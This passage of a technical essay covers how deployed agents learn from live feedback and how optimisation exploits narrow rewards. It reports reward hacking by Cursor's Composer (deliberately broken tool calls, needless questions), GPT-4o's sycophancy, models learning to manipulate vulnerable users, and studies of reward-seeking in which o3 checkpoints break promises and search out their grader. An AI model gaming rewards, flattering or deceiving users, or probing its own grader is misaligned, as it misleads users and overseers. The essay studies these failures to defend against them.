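2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
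5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that the training signal is noisy even then, and that progress is visible only with large batches. They expect older data to make matters worse, partly because the engine could push a behaviour beyond the point where it still helps. (Fresh data did not prevent every problem, as Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by deliberately making broken tool calls.)

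A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions, measured the method's effect on Composer 1.5. With the method, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster.

These figures come without sample sizes, margins of error or test lengths. If 10 per cent of interactions led to a dissatisfied message (an invented base rate), the second figure, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent, would bring this to 9.69 per cent. For that difference to equal two standard errors, each version would need about 73,000 independent interactions. Cursor has far more traffic than that, so chance is probably not the main worry, although many interactions come from the same users and are not independent.

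More importantly, the announcement does not state how many cycles produced the gains in the comparison, or whether the gains kept growing with further cycles. It also does not make clear how the company identifies messages that express dissatisfaction. An edit can remain in the code because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely.

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model trained with more simulated tasks and a new kind of written feedback, and does not mention live updates. Cursor and SpaceXAI then jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Training a new model on stored interactions differs from updating a released one every few hours, though a company could do both. In *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Bonifacic (2026)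 reported on 30 November 2026 that the Cursor product had become Grok Build.

### Lyft's driver values

Unlike a code suggestion, which has little effect on the next user's request, matching a Lyft driver with a rider changes where the driver ends up and therefore which later requests the company can serve. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes a system that learns to take this into account.

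Every few seconds, Lyft matches open requests with available drivers. Each possible pair of rider and driver has a weight, and the software chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight. When drivers are scarce, always choosing the nearest one can make pick-up trips longer and longer, because each long trip to a rider leaves fewer drivers free for the next requests.

The new system calculates the weights from learned values. The value V(s) is the amount that an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 that day and another earns $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. Leaving out cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the weight of a trip is

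r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the fare, s is the driver's present state and s′ is the state at the destination. Suppose that a driver's current position is worth $200. One rider offers a $50 fare to a suburb where a driver's value is $150, and another offers $45 to a district where it is $190. The weights are 0 and $35, so the system prefers the second trip despite its lower fare. A plain bandit method, which ignores such later effects, would choose the first.

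After each match, the system moves the estimate for the starting point a small step towards the result:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + V(s′) − V(s))

With a step size α of 0.1, the $45 trip raises the value of the starting point from $200 to $203.50. Drivers who wait without a passenger lower the value of their location a little every few seconds. These updates never stop, so the values follow the market. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to it at the end of the week.

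Lyft's system adds up separate values for small map squares, periods of the day, types of vehicle and some of their combinations, rather than using a neural network. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning suitable for the task but not transparent enough for such a critical system. Keeping separate values also limits the damage from a bad update, since an unusual evening in Miami mainly changes the values for Miami evenings.

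The system can only move drivers to places where riders want to go, so its effects build up slowly. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched it on. In tests that alternated between the old and new systems in most Lyft markets, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft used these results to estimate additional revenue of more than $30 million a year.

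That sum comes from the company's internal models, and Azagirre and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Behdin and colleagues cite it as evidence for agents that never stop learning, but the comparison does not isolate continual learning, because the old system did not use driver values at all. Earlier systems elsewhere learned such values from stored data and kept them fixed for about a week, and a system like that might have delivered much of the gain. A third test condition with weekly updates would have shown how much the live updates contributed.

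### Learning the settings of a bidding controller

Meta used a narrower design for the software that bids in ad auctions on its customers' behalf. The existing bidding rule is a formula that staff can explain to advertisers, and it has a couple of dozen parameters. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) kept the formula and used reinforcement learning only to find better parameter values.

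The researchers trained the model offline, on logged data. For two weeks they added random noise to the bids on a small share of traffic, typically changing each bid by about 5 per cent and never by more than half. This lowered performance by about 0.5 per cent, close to the most the company would accept. The log covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

A neural network then learned to predict how much value a campaign would gain after a given bid, and the engine adjusted the formula's parameters to raise this prediction. Such networks tend to overrate bids that are rare in the log, so the training method penalised high predictions for them. In a simulator, a weak penalty made learning unstable and a strong one left the formula almost unchanged. An intermediate penalty kept the gain above 0.5 per cent late in training. The researchers then discarded the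 network and deployed the formula with its new parameters.

On live traffic, the main performance measure rose by 0.17 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.30. A second test after launch, which compared the old values against the new ones, showed a gain of 0.16 per cent. Each test covered about 50 billion ad impressions, yet the uncertainty was almost as large as the effect. This is a reason to ask for margins of error even from companies with enormous traffic.

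Even a gain this small can quickly make up for the losses from exploration. If the noisy bids had run on a hypothetical 5 per cent of traffic, the gain on all traffic would have offset the loss in about two days.

*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that keeps adapting. An existing controller adjusts the bids every few seconds, and once a day a neural network sets two of the controller's gains for each campaign. The network can leave each gain at its standard value or raise or lower it by a fixed proportion, so there are only nine combinations. Its choices are stored in a table, and it plays no part in the bidding. Part of each campaign's budget goes to randomly chosen combinations, which supply fresh data for periodic retraining.

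The network predicts spending and cost per click separately. The system gives more weight to low costs early in a campaign, because unspent money remains available later, and more weight to spending the budget towards the end. Engineers can change this balance without retraining. In a seven-day A/B test, cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25 per cent, and revenue stayed about the same. Over the next two months, costs were 0.7 to 1 per cent lower than in a small comparison group, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that difference statistically.

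Both companies gave up some potential improvement to control what could go wrong. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only bidding strategies that the formula can express, and that it is reliable only near the old settings.

### Late feedback and long tasks

Composer's users typically responded within an hour of an edit, which suited a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less. Users will then give feedback less often, but it will be clearer because they will be judging a finished result. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) continues this trend, describing training weighted towards problems that take many hours. If a task takes eight hours and a new checkpoint appears every five, the feedback always concerns a model that has already been replaced. The company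 then has to slow down the updates, correct for old data or learn from unfinished work.

Long tasks also make it harder to tell which actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. In its basic form, the policy gradient weights every token in a task by the same R − b. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist, and still solves the problem. The update then reinforces the mistaken call along with the 299 good ones. Over many tasks, the mistake should lower the average reward slightly, but detecting such a small effect takes a lot of data.

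Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly with written feedback on specific mistakes. The training system finds the turn where the model went wrong and inserts a short hint there. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint might list the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the invalid call a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The system then trains the model to produce these new probabilities without the hint, for that turn only, while still applying the reward for the whole task. Cursor also used the method for faults in coding style and communication, but does not report how much it helped on its own. The method requires something that can recognise the mistake and write a useful hint, which is easy for a missing tool and much harder for a poor design decision made hours earlier.

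### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Live feedback increases the risk because it mostly reflects what users are doing now. If one request in a thousand involves an old programming language, and the model becomes 10 per cent worse at it, the overall score falls by only about 0.01 per cent. An ordinary A/B test would not detect this, so engineers need a separate test for each skill they want to keep.

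On-policy learning seems to reduce forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks either by reinforcement learning or by imitating example answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting was closely related to how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. On-policy training tends to move them less because it reinforces answers the model already gives some of the time. This is encouraging for systems like Composer's, but training on one new task is a much milder test than updating a model several times a day for months.

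A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, with a new pair in each of a long series of tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was as high as 89 per cent early in the series but had fallen to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task, about the level of a simple linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large. Resetting a very small share of the least useful units at regular intervals preserved plasticity.

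Those networks were far smaller than a language model and started from random weights, so the result may not apply to small updates of a large pretrained model. A company that regularly adopts new base models may also replace each one before the problem becomes noticeable. The risk is greater for an agent meant to keep the same network for years, such as a robot that learns throughout its working life.

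Behdin and colleagues point out that both problems come from neural networks, not from continual learning. Lyft's table of values supports this, since each update changes only a few entries. But a table requires engineers to list the relevant factors beforehand, which is feasible for drivers in a city and hardly possible for source code. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy with no sign of the problem in the training data. A score that has stopped rising may therefore mean that the model has little left to learn, or that it has lost the ability to learn. One way to find out is to train a fresh copy of the original model on the same recent data and see whether it outperforms the deployed one.

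## How optimisation exploits a narrow performance measure

A score that keeps rising can be a bad sign, because an optimisation engine can often raise it without improving what people wanted from the agent. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

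Goodhart's law covers several failures that need different remedies. In selection error, the optimiser picks a setting because a measurement error raised its score. In over-optimisation, the search pushes the agent into conditions where the proxy and the goal diverge, so a higher score brings a worse result. In reward hacking, the agent scores well through behaviour the designers did not want, which can include manipulating the users whose reactions supply the score. The boundaries between these failures are not sharp, and one agent can have all three at once.

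### Selection error

Lucky errors inflate the winning score of a search, and they also lower the quality of the winner. Suppose an engine scores 1,000 settings once each. Their true quality X follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score is X̂ = X + Z, where Z is an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0. The best of the 1,000 settings has a true quality of about 3.2, but the engine sees only X̂. In this case, the formula that Gao and colleagues give for the expected quality behind a score reduces to

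E[X | X̂] = X̂ × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has a variance of 1, the highest score is about 4.6 on average. Half of that is error, so the winner's expected true quality is 2.3. If the error has a variance of 9, the highest score averages about 10.2, but nine-tenths of that is error, so the winner's expected true quality is only 1.0. The less accurate measure therefore gives a winning score more than twice as high, while the setting it selects is on average less than half as good.

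A longer search helps only a little. With an error variance of 9, testing a million settings instead of 1,000 raises the highest score to about 15.4 and the winning setting's quality to 1.5. Under these assumptions, expected quality always increases with the score, so a fall in true quality points to another failure or to extreme errors being more common than a normal distribution allows.

Testing fewer settings several times each is often a better use of the same number of trials. If the engine uses its 1,000 trials to test 111 settings nine times each, the variance of each setting's average error falls from 9 to 1, and the winner's expected quality rises from 1.0 to 1.8. But repetition only reduces errors that change from trial to trial. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer, may overrate long answers, and it will overrate the same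 long answer every time.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when an engine optimises hard against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

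They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward and the weights do change. For both, the researchers measured how far behaviour had moved from the initial policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))]

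The average is over responses from the new policy π, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation turns it into a loss. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

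| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

It is hard to over-optimise with best-of-n sampling, because each additional unit of d takes many times more responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. In the experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

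Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

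The researchers think the downturn comes mainly from responses that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will give higher scores to longer answers well beyond the point where extra length helps.

These experiments are dated in that they used models of the GPT-3 generation and a single set of tasks. A more lasting limitation is that they treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the results leave out any difference between the response a human judge picks and the one that would serve that person best. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy.

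The shape of the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. It also notes that the original work found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, so an engineer can't calculate beforehand how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

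### Composer's two hacks

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that appeared while Composer, Cursor's coding agent, was learning from its users' reactions.

Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its Composer model then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the example would be discarded and the failure would not count against it.

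Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20 per cent. A genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded broken call earns 0, so the agent has an incentive to make broken calls. Cursor repaired the reward by counting broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, a genuine attempt is the better choice again. The size of the penalty matters. An attempt with success probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, so with a penalty of only 0.5, broken calls would still score higher than genuine attempts on every task with less than a 25 per cent chance of success.

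Discarding examples can do more damage than one would expect from these numbers. The policy gradient weights each example by R − b, where b is the baseline, so leaving an example out has the same effect as giving it a reward of b. If b is the average reward over all tasks and equals 0.4, a discarded call counts as a reward of 0.4, and the agent gains by breaking the call whenever the chance of success is below 70 per cent. A separate baseline for each task would remove most of this incentive, because a hard task would then have a low baseline.

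In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses with an edit would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

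This second repair was probably harder. A flat penalty is enough for deliberately broken tool calls because nobody wants them, but a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. With the same illustrative rewards, and 0 for a question, asking has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the chance of success is below 50 per cent. A penalty of 0.4 per question would lower that threshold to 30 per cent. The penalty needs to be large enough to discourage needless questions without bringing back rash edits, and the best value presumably differs between users.

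### Users as a check on the score

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because every step that turns reactions into rewards gives a model something to exploit. They argue that it also makes hacks more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. And if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

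That last condition is the one in doubt. Cursor's own cases only partly support the argument, since the company credits monitoring for catching the needless questions and does not explain how it found the broken calls. The argument also suits programming better than chat, because code that doesn't run annoys its user at once, while a chat user may be pleased with bad advice.

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how optimising for a narrow performance measure can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the version released on 25 April 2025 was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

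The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A modest change in the weights of a combined score can reverse a model's behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary measure and gains 3 on user ratings. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, flattery loses 0.8 points and gains 0.6, so training discourages it. At 30 per cent, it loses 0.7 and gains 0.9, so training encourages it.

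User approval also influenced the decision to release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline tests missed the problem and that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but good results with users in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to release it. The reward and the release test thus had the same weakness. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

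Users' complaints exposed the problem within days, so the episode does not fully refute Cursor's argument. But those complaints came in words and were not among the signals that OpenAI was optimising, while the ratings and A/B tests were favourable. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

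Experiments give clearer evidence that user feedback can teach manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

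Manipulation that targets a small share of users is hard to find by sampling. If it occurs in 2 per cent of conversations, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none, and needs to read about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Overall ratings would improve slightly, because the manipulated users are satisfied. The experiments used simulated users, who may be easier to manipulate than real ones. They show that training can find such tactics where they work, but not how often the tactics would work on people. The results are still a strong reason not to rely on affected users to complain.

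### Models that learn to please their grader

A more general hack is to learn what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model's output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It overlaps with reward hacking, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, distinguishes the two. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped is hacking the reward, perhaps only from habit. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

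In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A model can also act on what it has learned about a grader without writing anything down, so its written reasoning is not a dependable measure of this behaviour.

Behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter either, since a reward-seeker and a model that serves its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style, f, and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the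 preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users don't) − rate of f (users want f, grader doesn't)

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. Some comparisons replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

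The opposing preference was essential because, in early trials with only one authority per set of documents, models assumed that the others would agree with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style after training on documents in which European law required it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers used documents rather than instructions in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

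The method was tested on models with known aims. Three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b had learned to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had a gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original model.

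The main test used checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Comparisons without the grader changed little, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the wider gap.

Another test concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

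| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before seeing any of the documents. The test with documents mainly showed that it could keep its word, and did so when it had learned that honesty scores well. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

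These claims concern only coding tasks and checkpoints of one model without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents may also have favoured one authority in a way the researchers did not notice, and in some settings the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents.

The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project from December 2026, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model can't overturn the original result, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

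### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking appears in some training runs but not others, the training tasks may be the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

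An idealised update shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that training raises or lowers the share of each kind of behaviour in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. A trait that appears in a share q of episodes then changes by

Δq = ηq(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀)

where η is the step size, R₁ is the average reward of episodes with the trait and R₀ the average of those without it. Now imagine 20 environments, each with its own trick that adds 0.5 to the reward there and nothing elsewhere. Reasoning about the grader adds 0.2 everywhere. If all the training takes place in one environment, the local trick has the larger advantage and spreads faster. If the same number of episodes covers all 20, each trick helps in only a twentieth of them, for an average advantage of 0.025, while reasoning about the grader still has its 0.2.

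In the toy model behind *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between the conditions where it wins and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but a toy model can't locate that boundary for a real system. Under the idealised update, a trait that is absent at the start (q = 0) never spreads, so something else has to explain where the first instances come from.

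If the hypothesis holds, it complicates the standard advice to vary training. Varied training let the network at the Hamburg accelerator cope with changed beams and a failed magnet. The risk hardly applies to that network, because it only converts measurements into magnet settings and cannot represent a grader. It applies more to a language model, whose training data includes many descriptions of how developers train and score such systems.

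### How well the remedies work

Repairing the reward is one of the best-supported remedies. Cursor reports that such repairs stopped both of Composer's hacks. Rosu and Wang (2026) describe another case in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation by itself, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

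A judge then compared two investigations of the same target, and this measure proved more robust. Some harmless targets also had to be included so that raising the alarm every time was no longer rewarded. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged the harmless targets.

Repair has to wait until somebody has recognised the hack, and even then it may fail against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against a bad behaviour might only teach the model what the grader now punishes.

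Early stopping takes little effort, and it follows directly from the over-optimisation curves. But the peak in those curves is in the gold score, which a real project doesn't have, so the engineer needs some independent measurement to find it. Early stopping also doesn't prevent a hack that raises the measured score from the start of optimisation, such as the broken tool calls.

Developers usually limit how far the new policy moves from the old one by penalising the KL divergence between them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like early stopping. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score, though they caution that the result may depend on their training settings. Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. In the 2024 study of direct methods,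 models kept close to the old policy relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length did not stop over-optimisation in that study, and may have made it worse.

Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the example with 1,000 settings and an error variance of 9, averaging two equally noisy and independent measures would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.0 to about 1.4. Averaging two measures that share the same error gives no improvement. The GPT-4o update shows that adding a measure to a weighted sum can do harm when it dilutes a better one. It is safer to keep at least one measure out of the sum and use it only to check the result.

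Developers can also repair a learned reward by retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements of the optimised policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run of length d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and splitting that distance into two rounds would add 1.2. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. The extra rounds would also not change selection error.

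Direct evidence is scarcest for hard constraints. A cap on the share of responses that consist of a question would have stopped Composer's slide without anyone having to find the right penalty per question. But a constraint works only on quantities someone thought to measure, and a search tends to end up at the limit, where measurement errors determine which settings pass.

The most basic constraint is to deny the agent access to its own scoring. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints opened the grading script or otherwise searched for the grader in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. Blocking this access removes one way to get a false score but does not correct the reward's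 other faults.

### A rising proxy and a flat held-out score

The most useful warning sign is a proxy that keeps rising while held-out results stay flat or fall. If both rise but the proxy rises faster, selection error may fully explain the gap, and the engine is still making progress. Once the held-out score levels off, further optimisation will bring little benefit and may do damage. A clear fall means that the engine has over-optimised the proxy, and the engineer should return to an earlier setting and look for the cause.

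Noise can make an agent's held-out performance appear to fall as its proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score rises from 70 to 80 per cent while the success rate on 400 held-out tasks falls from 61 to 58 per cent. If the two success rates come from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference is about 3.5 points, so the fall could easily be chance. A 3-point drop would equal two standard errors only with roughly 2,100 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

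The held-out measure should also differ in kind from the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests used new conversations but, like the added reward, measured whether users were pleased. A test of whether the advice was sound might have given a different result. Reward-seeking models pose a harder problem because they may do well on any test they recognise. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

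Simple counts of what the agent does are therefore worth recording alongside the scores. Examples are the share of requests that end in an edit, the share of tool calls that fail and the average length of a response. None of these has a correct value, but a steady trend that nobody intended gives engineers a reason to read the transcripts. One such count, the share of responses with an edit, exposed Composer's needless questions.

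## Releasing, monitoring and reversing changes

Engineers who see a worrying trend, such as Composer's falling share of edits, first have to find its cause, because the trend alone does not show that the agent needs new parameters. If they then change the agent, a staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach and lets them withdraw it quickly.

New parameter values need as much care as new code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that changes to configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, although the underlying defects were in code. A new parameter value can likewise expose an old bug by causing the software to run untested code.

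### Deciding whether to tune

On 6 November 2026, Microsoft described a release workflow for agents on its Foundry service. A cycle starts on a schedule or when a monitor raises an alert. The monitor scores live conversations on questions such as whether the agent followed its instructions, chose the right tool and had support for its statements. It also flags tool errors and repeated write calls, which could cause a refund agent to pay a customer twice.

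Before anyone tunes the agent, engineers check for other causes:

- **Outage.** If a tool is timing out or returning errors, the tool needs repair.
- **Changed traffic.** A surge in a new type of request may call for new tools, rules or tests first.
- **Changed grader.** A new grading prompt or threshold moves the scores even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

A change in traffic is easy to mistake for a fault in the agent. Suppose a refund agent handles 90 per cent of ordinary requests correctly but only 40 per cent of late ones. If late requests grow from 10 to 30 per cent of the traffic, the overall success rate drops from 85 to 75 per cent, although the agent has not changed. An engineer can detect this by measuring the success rate separately for each type of request. To check whether a change in the grader has affected the scores, the engineer can score the same stored responses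 with the old grader and the new one.

An agent can also get worse when its code hasn't changed. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* lists a newly deployed model as one possible cause and recommends comparing every new version with a fixed baseline.

Some faults do not recur when engineers try to reproduce them. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes a Foundry feature that converts recorded failures into scenarios for a simulated user, then runs the unchanged agent on them before proposing any edit. This helps avoid crediting an edit with fixing a fault that would not have recurred anyway. A fault that appears in 30 per cent of conversations will be absent from 70 per cent of reruns even without a repair. If none of the chosen failures recurs, the search for edits has nothing to improve.

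Once tuning seems right, the team in the November workflow picks one objective and turns its other requirements into limits. A candidate meant to improve quality must reach a target gain on the failing tasks without doing worse on the others, pass every critical safety and business check, and stay within limits on cost and delay. For a candidate meant to save money, quality may vary only within an agreed margin. Such limits prevent a hundred politer replies from offsetting one double refund, which a weighted sum could allow.

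### From candidate to full release

The release of one proposed change then runs as follows:

1. Fix all live traffic to the present version.
2. Create the candidate and record its exact version number.
3. Have an engineer review the change.
4. Run the candidate and the present version on the same held-out cases.
5. Run the candidate unseen beside the live system.
6. Send it a small share of real traffic, for example 1 per cent.
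7. Compare the two versions, then either increase the share in stages or return all traffic to the old version.
8. After full release, make the new version the baseline and keep the old one ready to serve.

Foundry sends traffic to the newest version by default, so Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises fixing the serving version before creating the candidate. Otherwise, users could reach the candidate before anyone has tested it. A label such as "latest" causes a similar problem because it may point to a different version by the time of the release. A company that operates in several regions has to repeat the checks in each one because the available models, tools and settings can differ.

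Held-out tests can cause damage even if nobody adopts the candidate. When Foundry evaluates an agent, the agent actually calls its tools, so a test can change a customer's order. Microsoft warns that isolating the program that runs the agent does not isolate a production database. The candidate needs read-only access or separate test accounts.

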